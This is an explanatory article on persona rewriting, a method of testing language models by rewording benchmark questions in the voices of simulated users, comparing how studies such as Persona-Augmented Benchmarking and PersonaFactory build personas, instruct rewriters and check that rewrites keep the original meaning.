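# Using simulated user personas to reword test questions for language models

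## Why the wording of a test question matters

Persona rewriting is a method of testing large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, on questions worded as different people might ask them. A researcher gives a language model a question from an existing test and a short description of an imagined person, such as a retired shopkeeper or a teenager who speaks English as a second language. The model rewrites the question in that person's words, and another model answers it. If the answering model got the original right but gets the new version wrong, the change in wording may be the cause. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) applied the method in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, with 1,200 imagined people, three tests and ten models.

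### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and describes each as a task and a metric that together stand for some ability. One of its examples is GSM8K, where the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, which means a program gives the point only if the model's answer agrees with the one stored in the answer key. About 81% of the benchmarks in the review used exact match for at least part of their marking, and 41% used nothing else. Others gave partial credit, or had people or another language model do the grading.

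Test results are usually reported as accuracy, the share of questions that the model got right. A model that gets 870 of 1,000 right has an accuracy of 87%. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two ways to read that number. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the specific questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions, and it has a larger margin of error because the benchmark is only a sample of that population. A difference between two models can therefore be significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

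NIST's distinction concerns other questions, but the same reasoning applies to other wordings. Each benchmark question uses one of the many phrasings in which someone could have asked it. Adding a thousand more questions in the same style gives a better sample of questions but not of phrasings. Bean and colleagues point out that exams for humans seldom repeat a question in several phrasings, but suggest that benchmarks for language models should, because sensitivity to small changes in a prompt (the text a model receives) is a known weakness of these models. Plain paraphrasing is enough to show this weakness. When Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues reworded six multiple-choice benchmarks in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 34 models from 2024 or earlier lost accuracy, though their ranking stayed roughly the same.

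Truong and colleagues argue that prominent benchmarks are written in the style of standardised tests or technical documentation, while people who use chat assistants write informally and leave out context. This is a problem of external validity, which is whether a result from test conditions holds in ordinary use. *Best Practice* (2026) uses the example of a customer-facing application. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. To learn how useful a model will be in such an application, evaluators should test it with prompts and a style of interaction close to what customers produce.

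### Register, dialect and individual style

Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, sort varieties of language by where the variation comes from. A dialect comes from the social background of the people who use it, such as their region, nation, class or ethnicity. A register comes from the situation, so the same woman writes differently to her bank than to her sister, even though her background is the same. The narrowest variety is an idiolect, the language of a single person. Individual style is a plainer term for the habits that make one person's messages recognisable, such as clipped sentences or frequent question marks.

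An example of a short factual question is "At what temperature does water boil at sea level, in degrees Celsius?" The answer is 100. Here is the question in four voices.

| Voice | Wording |
|---|---|
| Formal register | Please state the boiling point of water at sea level, in degrees Celsius. |
| Casual register | hey what temp does water boil at? sea level, in celsius pls |
| Dialect (Scots) | Whit temperature does watter bile at, at sea level, in Celsius? |
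| One person's style | Water. Sea level. Boils at how many Celsius?? |

The answer is 100 in every version, but the versions are difficult in different ways. In Scots (which some class as a dialect of English and others as a separate language), "bile" means "boil", while in standard English it is a digestive fluid. A model trained on little Scots could misread the word, and the casual version has no similar ambiguity. A tester who groups all these differences under "style" will learn that a model makes mistakes but not which features of the wording cause them.

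The way language models learn gives a general reason to expect them to do worse on some dialects. A model learns from a large body of text, and Grieve and colleagues argue that it is in effect a model of whichever language varieties that text contains. If the text includes little writing from some group, we should expect the model to work less well for that group. This argument does not show how large the effect is in any particular model.

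A user persona, the description of an imagined user that guides the rewriting, tends to mix sources of variation such as dialect and register. "A retired shopkeeper from Glasgow" specifies the user's background and, loosely, his dialect, but not whether he is writing to his bank or texting his grandson. Unless the instructions specify the register, it will be whatever the rewriting model happens to produce.

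### The old answer key still works

The method depends on the principle that two wordings that ask the same thing have the same correct answer, so testers can mark the new wording with the old answer key. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state the corresponding requirement for models in *Same Question, Different Answers*: "meaning-preserving rephrasings should yield meaning-preserving outputs".

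Rewording test questions is attractive partly because it takes less work than writing new ones. A new question needs a new answer that somebody has to check, whereas a reworded question keeps the original answer. DS-1000, one of the benchmarks that Truong and colleagues used, contains 1,000 programming problems. Rewording each problem for 1,200 personas yields up to 1.2 million test items.

Keeping the answer key also lets a researcher compare results question by question. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in the original wording. After rewording, it gets ten of those 80 wrong and eight of the other 20 right. Its score falls only from 80 to 78, but its result has changed on 18 questions. Faghih and colleagues saw this pattern with ordinary paraphrases. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five points, while up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong.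 The newest models in their study were GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, which newer models have since overtaken. Even without the key, if a question has only one right answer and a model answers two equivalent wordings differently, a researcher knows that at least one of the answers is wrong.

A rewrite must ask for the same thing as the original question and keep whatever is needed to answer it. This requirement is called meaning preservation. Suppose a question asks for the boiling point of water at sea level in Celsius. If the rewrite drops "in Celsius", 212 becomes a good answer, but the answer key still marks it wrong. If it drops "at sea level", a model that asks about altitude is being careful. In both cases, the evaluated model loses the point because of a fault in the rewrite.

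The principle does not apply to every question. Faghih and colleagues accept that variation can be harmless or even welcome in summaries and creative writing, and a child who asks why the sky is blue may well deserve a different answer from the one a physics student gets. Other tasks depend on the exact wording, as when a user wants a sentence translated or a passage copied exactly. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) reword users' messages to produce training data, but their software detects and skips such tasks, as well as requests for computer code. Truong and colleagues did rewrite programming problems, so the two groups evidently disagree about how much a technical request can be reworded.

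### Three jobs for language models

A persona test uses language models in three roles. The rewriter rewords the question. The judge model rates the rewrite, most importantly on whether it keeps the original meaning. The evaluated model answers the reworded question, and only its answers count towards the score.

Truong and colleagues illustrate the sequence with an item from CoQA, a benchmark of passages with questions about them. In the passage, Lucy is waiting for heart surgery, and an elderly Chinese neighbour brings her hot soup almost every day, although they share almost no common language. The question is "What is the first phrase I learn?" and the expected answer is "Thank you". The passage and question together form the seed question, which is the benchmark item before anyone rewords it.

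The rewriter received a persona and the passage, with instructions to keep the key information and add nothing new. Its version, the persona rewrite, often uses "'cause" and "gonna". It also changes the doorbell to a knock at the door, which doesn't matter here. Near the end, Lucy still starts her Chinese with "thank you". The judge model then received the new passage, the question and the correct answer. It had to return 1 if the answer followed from the text and 0 if it did not, and it returned 1. The evaluated model then saw only the rewritten passage and the question. It answered "ni hao", Mandarin for hello, which was marked wrong.

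That wrong answer was tempting even before the rewording, since Lucy mentions in both versions that she can already say hello in Chinese. Showing that the slang caused the error would require the same model's answer to the original passage, and many more items like this one.

The three jobs need not go to three different models. Truong and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B, openly available models from Google and Alibaba, both to rewrite and to judge, and both were also among the ten models under evaluation. This is convenient, but a model that misreads a sentence while rewriting it may misread it in the same way while judging. Doan and colleagues chose a judge from outside the families of models that generated their material, since models tend to favour their own output. A separate judge helps with that bias, but the best automatic tool for deciding whether two texts mean the same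 thing is still a language model, and the test exists because language models may not interpret unfamiliar wording reliably.

### Three practices under one name

Researchers use "persona prompting" for three practices that have little in common beyond the character sketch.

The most familiar approach is to give the answering model a role, or model persona. The prompt opens with a line such as "You are an expert in physics" and continues with the question in its usual wording. Users began doing this soon after the release of ChatGPT in the hope of better answers. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it works, using nine models and 27 tasks. Expert roles helped or made no significant difference in at least 78% of the tasks for every model, but irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, could lower a model's score by almost 30 percentage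 points. The study measured how models react to a role and did not reword the questions.

A researcher can instead tell the model about the user, for example that he is a retired shopkeeper from Glasgow, and then give his question, again in standard wording. The model may then tailor its reply to him. Doan and colleagues do this at one stage of their work, giving the model that writes the assistant's replies a hidden instruction that describes the imagined user's background and writing habits. They leave the instruction out of the saved conversations so that a model trained on those conversations has to infer the user's manner from the user's messages.

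Persona rewriting rewords the question without telling the evaluated model anything about the persona. For example, the model may see a question worded as a shopkeeper would ask it, but it isn't told that a shopkeeper is asking. If the score then changes by more than chance, the cause must be either the new style or a change in meaning that the judge model missed. If the prompt also described the user, a changed answer might instead come from what the model assumes about shopkeepers.

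The confusion is understandable because the rewriter does play a role. Truong and colleagues' instructions to it begin with "You are:" followed by the persona, just as a prompt assigning a persona to a model would. But the rewriter writes the question and has no part in answering it.

### Where the method came from

Persona rewriting combines two older lines of work, one of which is generating artificial training text. By 2018, dialogue researchers were giving chatbots short biographies in a dataset called PersonaChat. In 2024, Chan and colleagues released PersonaHub, a very large collection of brief character descriptions derived from web data. Truong and colleagues report that rewriting mathematics questions with these characters produced more varied training text, and that models trained on it did better on standard mathematics benchmarks. Such collections are still used mainly for training.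 Doan and colleagues, for example, have built more than 740,000 personas and about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages for that purpose. Truong and colleagues used characters from PersonaHub to reword tests instead.

The other line of research is on how sensitive models are to wording. In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues formalized it with invariance tests, which change an input in ways that should not matter and check that the output stays the same. By 2024, Sclar and colleagues had found that trivial formatting changes could shift accuracy by up to 76 points. The models in those studies are long out of date, so the figures are of historical interest.

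Some earlier studies already linked wording to the writer's demographic group. In 2016 Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues studied how demographic groups differ in their writing on Twitter and found that swapping individual words failed to capture the differences, which is a reason to rewrite whole sentences. Early in 2025 Arora, Karimi and Flek had Meta's Llama 2 reword commonsense questions for different genders and age groups, and two models did worse on the more expressive and less formal versions. Truong and colleagues objected that a rewriter given only a single trait, such as age, is likely to exaggerate it. Their own personas combine such a trait with an occupation, a hobby or an opinion.

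## How a persona is turned into a rewritten question

A persona rewrite starts from a description of an imagined person, an instruction to the rewriter, and the seed question. Researchers differ most over the description. Some write a single sentence about who the person is and leave the rewriter to work out how that person would write. Others list the person's writing habits, down to whether they end a message with a full stop. The choice affects how much the wording changes and how much of the original request remains.

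### From 100 characters to 1,200 personas

Truong and colleagues took 100 base personas from the PersonaHub collection. To make them differ as much as possible, they drew one at random and then kept adding whichever description brought in the most new 4-grams (sequences of four consecutive items in a text). The personas include a taxi driver who is switching to an electric fleet, a Muay Thai fighter, a critic who dislikes films about clones and a sound engineer who specialises in raccoon noises. Varied descriptions don't guarantee varied rewrites, because few of them mention how the person writes.

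Next, they attached attributes of four kinds, with three values each:

- native language (Chinese, English or Spanish)
- gender or sexual identity (male, female or LGBTQ+)
- education (less than high school, high school or college)
- age (teenager, adult or elderly)

Each variant carries only one of these, which gives 12 variants per character and 1,200 in total. Using every possible combination would have given 81 per character. Adding one attribute at a time makes it easier to see which attribute goes with a lower score, but real people have an age, an education and a native language all at once, so when the description gives only the age, the rewriter has to supply the rest.

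The attribute goes in front of the persona's description, as in "A elderly follower who binge-watches daily soap operas". Truong and colleagues reviewed the base personas by hand to remove those that would clash with an attribute, such as a neurologist who studies Parkinson's disease, who is unlikely to be a teenager. Some clashes remained. Every base persona received every attribute, so the 1,200 personas include a company's general counsel who did not finish high school and a teenage divorcee in a custody dispute. It is unclear from such a description whether the rewriter will follow the attribute or the base persona. They also concede that listing LGBTQ+ beside male and female mixes up gender identity and sexual orientation.

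The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet label each base persona as positive, neutral or negative in character so they could later check whether negative personas went with worse results. It labeled only four as negative, including a factory worker who distrusts the COVID-19 vaccine.

### An instruction without a word about style

After the persona, the rewriter receives five short sentences of instruction. It must rephrase any text "in your own words, without adding any new information". It must leave out greetings and preliminary remarks, keep the key information, and do its best to be understood by English speakers. If it cannot rephrase the text, it should answer "No." A second message then supplies the text.

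None of this mentions slang, spelling, grammar or sentence length. Truong and colleagues deliberately left such details out because they feared that a style guide would narrow the range of rewrites. The rewriter has to infer that a soap-opera fan might write differently from a C programmer. Truong and colleagues also write in the paper that they prompted for correct American English with no grammatical errors, but the printed instruction contains no such requirement, and their published example includes the sentence "The daughter talks English good".

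The phrase "key information" also leaves much to the rewriter's judgment. In the passage about Lucy and her neighbour's soup, the rewrite drops the names of Lucy and the neighbour's daughter, Nicole, and changes Shanghai to China. These changes don't affect the question about the first phrase Lucy learns. However, dropping Nicole's name would make a question about it unanswerable, and CoQA has between 10 and 25 questions for every passage.

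Gemma 3 27B, which had the option to decline a rewrite, did so for none of the CoQA passages, 10% of the DS-1000 problems and 21% of the items in CosmosQA, a multiple-choice test of commonsense reasoning. It mostly declined when it had difficulty interpreting the original or when the text triggered its safety guardrails. Whether it declined seems to have depended more on the text than on the persona. It declined the same 18% of CosmosQA items for a majority of personas, but declined more than half of the items for only 2% of personas.

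Truong and colleagues also discarded any rewrite shorter than three sentences. This catches failed outputs, but it also excludes rewrites that put a whole problem in one line, as some users of chat assistants do.

The paper is less clear about how much of each test item the rewriter reworded. Truong and colleagues say that both the context and the question reflect the persona, but in the printed prompt the rewriter receives only the context. The published example matches the prompt, pairing a passage full of slang with a single question in plain standard English. Unless the code differs from what they printed, they rewrote only the context.

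If so, their CoQA results concern a model's ability to read a story told in someone's voice, which is not quite the same as understanding a question asked in that voice. A question typed as "whats the 1st thing she learns to say" is difficult in a different way from a story whose narrator says "gonna". The distinction probably matters less for DS-1000, since the description of a programming problem contains most of the request.

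### A profile with two layers

PersonaFactory, which Doan and colleagues built to produce training data, uses much longer descriptions. Each profile has a background layer and a style layer. The background layer covers age, gender, region, occupation, education, native language, hobbies, attitude to AI and comfort with technology ("digital fluency"). The style layer covers typical sentence length, ways of framing a question, errors carried over from the native language, and switching between languages. It also has seven settings for chat: capitalisation, punctuation, emoji, abbreviations, typos, message structure, and greetings and sign-offs. Each profile also includes two to four personal quirks and a sample message.

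One persona is a 66-year-old woman who works part-time at a supermarket checkout in Zurich. She writes in complete sentences, likes exclamation marks and friendly emojis, and opens with "Grüezi", a Swiss German greeting. Her seed question is a request for more information on how an earthquake affected the people of Nepal and how the country is recovering. In the rewrite, she says "Grüezi!", mentions that she has been thinking about the earthquake, makes the same request, and ends with three question marks and two emojis.

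Language models wrote these profiles too, but software first fixed each person's region, occupation, age, gender, attitude to AI and digital fluency, drawing on lists of 177 countries and 575 occupations. It chose the occupation independently of the region because early trials had produced too many Swiss watchmakers and software engineers. The model then filled in the rest and derived the writing style from the background. It was instructed to avoid quirks that would fit most people of the same region, gender or education, and to avoid giving young people details such as floppy disks or Cold War nostalgia. A separate judge model kept about 95% of the profiles. The profiles still skew younger, better educated and more at ease with technology than the general population.

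The style in a PersonaFactory profile is therefore a language model's guess about how a person with a certain background would write, not an observation of real people. The same is true of the style in a rewrite by Truong and colleagues. Doan and colleagues have the guess written down before any rewriting starts, so a researcher can read it, change it and check whether the rewriter followed it.

### Rules for the rewriter

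The rewriting prompt is longer and stricter. The rewriter must ask for exactly the same thing in the same language and copy names, numbers, code and quotations unchanged. It may change only word choice, sentence length and politeness, and may not add facts from the persona's life. It should use one, or at most two, of the persona's habits in each message. Doan and colleagues also prohibit features that suggest a language model wrote the message, such as long dashes and openings like "Certainly!".

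The ban on background facts does not always work. One seed question asked for examples of situations where someone might need to make a quick decision. The rewrite for a persona who was a policy adviser at the British Home Office asked about asylum cases, including unaccompanied minors in a lorry. Doan and colleagues classify this as added content. An addition like that could change the correct answer to a benchmark question.

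Some protection comes from software rather than from instructions. The software masks quoted text, code, web addresses and numbers before a message goes to the rewriter, and restores them afterwards. If a masked item is missing from the rewrite, the rewriter has to try again. The software also rejects a rewrite that is less than half as long as the original. If a check keeps failing, the software returns the original message unchanged. That is a reasonable default for training data, but in a test the unchanged messages would need to be labelled, because counting them as rewrites would make the effect of style look smaller than it is.

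Another safeguard limits exaggeration. A profile may call for lowercase typing, abbreviations, emoji and a sign-off, and a rewriter that tries to fit them all into one short message produces a caricature. Doan and colleagues first allowed quirks in only a quarter of messages, chosen at random, but changing that proportion had no consistent effect. Telling the rewriter to use no more than two chat markers per message did help. Markers were greetings, sign-offs, emoji, slang, ellipses and repeated punctuation. The woman from Zurich uses a greeting, emoji and repeated question marks, so the rewriter would have had to drop at least one of these.

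With the cap, the share of rewrites that a judge model accepted as showing the persona's way of writing (style adoption) fell from about 64% to between 53% and 58%. The share that kept exactly the same request stayed at about 89%, and a judge found the messages more natural. Doan and colleagues now recommend the cap, but they produced their published conversations without it.

PersonaFactory can also translate the seed question for personas who don't speak its language. Translating literally first and then restyling worked better than doing both at once. In a trial on 300 conversations, the two-step version kept the request in 99% of messages, compared with 96% for the one-step version, though style adoption was about three points lower.

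### Matching the persona to the question

Truong and colleagues gave every question to every persona. PersonaFactory instead looks for a persona who could plausibly have asked the question. In its stricter mode, the persona's language must match that of the message. It then picks someone from a place that fits the message if it can, and otherwise someone whose profile is close to the message in meaning. If it finds nobody suitable, it leaves the message unchanged.

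Doan and colleagues tested the effect of matching personas to questions, with 400 conversations in each condition. Style adoption was 50.4% with a random persona who spoke the right language and 72.5% with a matched one. The share of messages that kept the intent also rose slightly, from 96.2% to 98.7%. They suggest that a plausible persona gives the rewriter something concrete to express. For example, a farmer's persona is easier to express in a question about crop rotation than a fashion blogger's.

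They also found that adding a message to the prompt describing the rewriter as a general text-transformation tool reduced style adoption by four to five points, with or without matching.

Matching personas to questions has a serious drawback for a benchmark. If farmers receive the farming questions and programmers the programming questions, a lower score for farmers could mean that their style is harder to understand or that their questions are harder. Truong and colleagues avoid this confusion by giving every persona the same questions, even though a Muay Thai fighter then has to describe a Python problem. Researchers who want the stronger style that comes with matching would need to compare each rewrite with its seed question and with a baseline rewrite in standard English, and to be careful when comparing one persona with another.

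### What a fuller description buys

To find out how much the persona description matters, Doan and colleagues rewrote the same 800 prompts in four ways, using Gemma 4 31B as the rewriter and changing only the persona text. The first condition had no persona. The second reduced the profile to a single sentence, in the style of PersonaHub. The third followed SynthPAI, a dataset of artificial Reddit discussions whose profiles combine personal attributes with a prose description of writing style. The fourth used the full PersonaFactory profile. A judge model then decided whether each rewrite showed the persona's style and whether it kept the original intent.

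| Description given to the rewriter | Average length in words | Style adopted | Intent kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| PersonaHub form | 13 | 5.5% | 99.8% |
| SynthPAI form | 83 | 43.5% | 98.0% |
| PersonaFactory | 280 | 69.2% | 96.1% |

A sentence describing who someone is had almost no effect on the style of the rewritten questions. Such a sentence represents PersonaHub fairly, since only 1.4% of the 200,000 personas in its public release contain any hint about writing. The style changed much more when the description covered writing habits.

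With the full profile, rewritten prompts kept the original intent in 99.3% of cases in English, but only 89.2% when the persona spoke another language. The intent check was lenient about added details, so even the English figure may be too high.

The style scores also have a weakness, because the judge compared every rewrite with the full PersonaFactory profile, including habits that the rewriter was never shown in the shorter conditions. A rewriter given only a baker's occupation can't infer that the baker types in lowercase. Doan and colleagues repeated the judging with a neutral list of writing habits that left out sample phrases, and PersonaFactory still came first under three judges. But that list also contained habits missing from the shorter descriptions. The scores therefore measure how well a rewriter follows a detailed specification, and a one-sentence persona provides little of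 that detail.

The short forms in the table were also versions of Doan and colleagues' own profiles. When they used personas from the original collections, PersonaFactory beat the PersonaHub descriptions but only matched the SynthPAI profiles, which include hand-written descriptions of style. A good paragraph may therefore work about as well as an elaborate profile.

A test on 518 real user messages compared giving the rewriter the persona's typing habits as a sentence or two of prose with giving them as a list of separate settings. The judge gave a usable verdict on 433 pairs. It preferred the list version in 60% of them and the prose version in 33%, and called the rest ties. Both versions kept the intent in 92% of cases. Three judges from outside the project also chose the list version more often, though for one of them the lead was small enough to be chance.

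The list looks less important in a stricter comparison, where Doan and colleagues turned the whole structured profile into prose with the same facts and about the same length. The judges saw no difference in style, though the structured version kept the request more often, by about five points, and read more naturally. Doan and colleagues still base their case for structure on the earlier test. Together, the two results suggest that the rewriter imitates a style better when it has more facts about it, whatever the layout.

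Even a full profile controls some writing habits better than others. Measured by simple counting rules, rewrites in the published conversations followed the persona's emoji setting 92% of the time, punctuation 70% and capitalisation 54%. For personas who write long messages, the typical rewrite was 1.56 times as long as the original, but for those who write short messages it was no shorter than the original. This is consistent with the instruction to drop nothing, but it means the method is worst at imitating terse users, who are common in practice.

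The results also depend on the rewriter and the seed questions. Over the whole collection, Gemma 4 31B adopted the style in 69.8% of messages and kept the intent in 98.6%, while the smaller Ministral 3 14B did so in 63.2% and 93.7%. Open-ended conversations were easier to restyle than dense instructions with many requirements. Benchmark questions tend to be more like the dense instructions.

### Styles set by a sociolinguist

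A researcher can also choose the style directly instead of having a language model derive it from a background. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated customers who chat with automated service agents. They draw on the sociolinguistic view that a persona is a social type that emerges from how someone talks. On this view, repeated hedging and apologising are what make someone recognisable as an "anxious customer".

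A sociolinguist on the project set eight personas by hand, including an Anxious Inquirer, a Frustrated Complainer and a Technophobe. Each persona has a level of none, low, medium or high for eight features:

- how often the customer asks questions
- how long the messages are
- hedges such as "maybe"
- politeness markers
- filler words such as "umm"
- words in capitals
- internet acronyms such as "lol"
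- how positive or negative the tone is

A set of rules, which the researchers call a behavioural contract, turns the levels into commands and counteracts the model's tendency to sound like a helpful assistant. For comparison, they described the same eight characters in the usual way, with adjectives, motivations and sample phrases.

Because the targets are rates, a computer can check them by counting, with no judge model. Konnelly and colleagues used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau to test whether personas with a higher setting for a feature showed more of it. A tau of 1 means the observed rates rise in the same order as the settings, 0 means no relationship, and a negative value means the rates tend to fall as the settings rise.

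They also measured whether the personas could be told apart. They built a fingerprint of each conversation from its sequences of two to four characters and compared the fingerprints in pairs. The score is the probability that two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

In 4,103 conversations, the adjective descriptions left the personas close to indistinguishable on average. The feature levels made them moderately distinguishable for all five service agents, and most of the simulating models also followed the specified style more closely. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly responded to the change. A model's family predicted the effect better than its general ability did, so a tester can't assume that the strongest model will be the best rewriter. Konnelly and colleagues add that a persona can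 match its specification and still sound unnatural.

The approach would need some restrictions before anyone used it on benchmark questions. In one example, a payment has failed. The Anxious Inquirer wonders whether she used an old card number and asks for help trying again, while the Frustrated Complainer blames the company and demands to speak to a real person. Simulated customers can make different requests like these, but a persona rewrite has to keep the request the same. Hedges, fillers and capitals can vary with little risk, but changing the number of questions or the tone of a complaint can easily alter the content.

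### Naming a group or specifying a style

The case for naming a group and letting the model choose the style comes partly from a study by Arora, Karimi and Flek. Truong and colleagues report that, in this study, explicit style guides limited the text's variety and matched the intended demographic groups less well than just naming the group. This is plausible because someone writing a style guide for "teenager" will probably think of slang and missing capitals but forget many subtler habits that a model has learned from its training text.

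The model may also portray teenagers inaccurately, and the tester has no specification to check the portrayal against. Truong and colleagues say that their personas do not represent how real groups write, and that their analysis concerns how models respond to the models' own assumptions about language. A low score on questions from a persona with little schooling therefore shows that the tested model does poorly with another model's portrayal of such a person.

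Naming a group can also produce less variety than expected. Nakano, Komatani and Takeuchi (2025), in *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems*, had GPT-4o play people whom a Japanese-language chatbot interviewed about their travels. Ten characters written by hand gave answers averaging 28.2 words, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 7.7 words. GPT-4o was then told to invent 100 more characters and make them as varied as possible. With these characters, the standard deviation was 7.0 words, slightly lower than before.

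The spread in answer length changed only when Nakano and colleagues specified how the characters should talk. They made half of them long-winded and half direct, and the standard deviation rose to 18.2 words. The long-winded characters averaged 50.7 words per answer and the direct ones 21.3. Varying whether the characters treated the chatbot as a human or as a machine, which is mainly a matter of attitude, left the standard deviation at 7.2. GPT-4o is now an old model, and interview answers are freer than rewrites of a fixed question, but a long list of different characters clearly does not guarantee different writing.

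Specifying the style also lets the tester change one feature at a time. If accuracy falls when the only change is missing punctuation, punctuation is the likely cause. However, somebody must decide which features matter, and the eight that Konnelly and colleagues chose include nothing about dialect grammar. Naming a group works well for a broad search for wordings that cause problems, while explicit features help the tester find out why they do.

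### Why a short persona can change much or little

Two studies seem to disagree about how well short persona descriptions work. Truong and colleagues got widely varied rewrites using a sentence from PersonaHub plus one attribute. The average cosine similarity (a measure of how alike two texts are, with identical texts scoring 1) between different rewrites of the same item was only 0.66. Doan and colleagues found that a sentence in the same form was barely better than no persona.

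Much of the difference probably comes from the instructions. A rewriter told to put a whole passage "in your own words" has to replace most of the wording, and the persona can influence every choice. Under the PersonaFactory prompt, the rewriter starts from the user's message and makes limited adjustments. It is not allowed to mention the persona's job or home, and a PersonaHub sentence contains little else, so the rewriter can use almost none of the description. Rewrites under this prompt kept 92% of the original's main vocabulary without a persona, and still kept 87% with a PersonaHub description.

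The added attributes matter as well. "Less than high school-educated" is a strong but crude hint about style. The short sentences that Doan and colleagues tested never included the person's age and seldom included a language.

The two groups also measured different things. Truong and colleagues measured how much rewrites differed from one another, which increases with any change to the text, including when a rewriter drops a name or replaces "Shanghai" with "China". Doan and colleagues measured whether a rewrite matched a particular style. A rewriter could score well on the first measure and badly on the second by changing many words without matching the intended style. Neither group tested the same persona with both a loose and a strict instruction, a comparison that would show how much of the variety comes from the persona and how much from the freedom to rephrase.

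## When two wordings ask the same question

A rewriter has to change a question's wording while still asking the same question. Which changes are allowed depends on what counts as the same question. There are at least four standards for this, and a rewrite can meet one and fail another.

### Four standards of sameness

- Same answer: the correct answer to the seed question still follows from the rewritten text.
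- Same request: the rewrite asks for the same thing, under the same constraints, and supplies the same information for answering.
- Same difficulty: the rewrite is no harder or easier to answer.
- No disclosure: the rewrite reveals nothing about the user that the seed question did not.

Truong and colleagues require a reworded question to have the same answer as the original. Doan and colleagues also have a judge model sort rewrites into "same request", "added content", "dropped content" and "scope change". About three in four messages in their collection count as the same request.

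Take the seed question "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How many minutes does the journey take?" The answer is 155.

| Rewrite | Same answer | Same request | Same difficulty | No disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train leaves 14:10 gets there 16:45, how many mins is that | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| train leaves 14:10 gets there 16:45, how long is that | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A train leaves at ten past two and gets in at quarter to five the same afternoon. How many minutes is that? | yes | yes | no | yes |
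| I'm a night nurse. A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How many minutes does it take? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| train leaves 14:10 gets there before 5, how many mins is that | no | no | no | yes |

In the second row, 155 minutes is still correct, but "2 hours 35 minutes" is now just as good, and a program that looks for "155" will mark the second answer wrong.

The same-request standard is stricter than the same-answer standard. If a rewrite keeps the request, the constraints and the information, the original answer is still correct, but it can also remain correct when some of those have changed. Difficulty and disclosure are separate from both standards. A rewrite can be exactly as hard as the original while asking for something else, and it can keep the request word for word while mentioning the user's job.

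Difficulty also depends on the reader. A tester can't require both versions to be equally hard for the evaluated model, because the test is meant to detect whether they are. The requirement makes more sense for a person familiar with the style. A Glaswegian, for example, should find a question in Scots no harder than the same question in standard English. If she finds it harder, the rewriter has made the question worse, and a lower score from the model is weak evidence of how well it handles Scots.

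### "Ni hao" and "thank you"

In the CoQA passage about Lucy and her neighbour's soup, the evaluated model answered "ni hao" instead of the answer key's "Thank you". The example passed the same-answer check, but the rewriter changed a lot of other things.

Besides dropping names and changing Shanghai to China, the rewriter left chicken off the list of foods and made a date vaguer. Nicole, the neighbour's daughter, bought the house next door "last October" in the original but "a while back" in the rewrite. If the question were when she bought the house, the rewrite would no longer contain the information needed to answer it correctly.

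The rewriter also strengthened a claim. In the original, Lucy is "not used to iPads", but in the rewrite she doesn't know how to use "those things", which makes her sound less capable than she does in the passage.

Another apparent change is probably a printing fault. In the original, Nicole's mother wants to know whether the food was too salty. The printed rewrite has "if i was too salty", which would change the meaning, since "salty" is also slang for resentful. But the same text has "he hand" for "her hand", "On time" for "One time" and "tool" for "took". Each of these words is missing all or part of its last letter, as if the edge of the table had cut off the ends of the lines.

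The rewrite also changed the sentence that decides the answer. In the original, Lucy is working on "some more Chinese words", and "Thank you" is "the first one". In the rewrite, she is trying to learn "some Chinese words" and "started with" thank you. The question also uses the word "first", so a model that relies on matching words loses a clue. But the rewriter dropped "more", which had implied that Lucy already knew some Chinese, so "thank you" looks even more like the start of her studies. It is hard to tell which change had more effect.

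The original question was already ambiguous, since Lucy can say hello in Chinese in both versions. The present tense of "What is the first phrase I learn?" and the end of the passage favour "thank you", but readers always had to choose the intended meaning.

The form of the answer is also odd, because "ni hao" appears in neither version. The model seems to have translated "hello" into Mandarin. If it had translated the right phrase, it would have answered "xiexie". Truong and colleagues scored CoQA partly by how many words of the correct answer appear in the model's answer, a measure that would have given "xiexie" no credit either.

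Truong and colleagues show this item rewritten for two personas, and the model failed on only one of the rewrites. The wording therefore probably had some influence, although a model can also answer the same text differently on different runs. Most likely, the new wording led the model to a reading that the original already allowed. This is a weakness in the model, but a milder one than failing to understand slang. A tester who wants to measure the effect of slang would do better to remove ambiguous seed questions before rewriting.

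### When the persona's job gets into the request

Doan and colleagues print seven rewrites in which they could trace particular phrases to particular fields of the persona's profile. They chose these examples because the traces were clear, so the seven are not typical of the collection. A judge model labelled each rewrite three times and classified four of the seven as added content.

One of the four is the Home Office policy adviser's version of a request for examples of situations that call for quick decisions. The rewrite narrows the request to asylum cases and lists four situations:

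- a child with a torn form and a flight in two hours
- a late-night tip-off about ten minors in a lorry
- a computer failure on the eve of a hearing
- a detainee whose legal representative is stuck in traffic

The user then asks for examples with "clearer policy/legal grey areas too". All three labels were "added content".

This rewrite fails all four standards. An answer about surgeons or pilots would suit the seed question but not the rewrite. The rewrite is harder because almost anyone can think of a situation that needs a quick decision, but few people know the grey areas of asylum law. It also makes the user's line of work fairly obvious.

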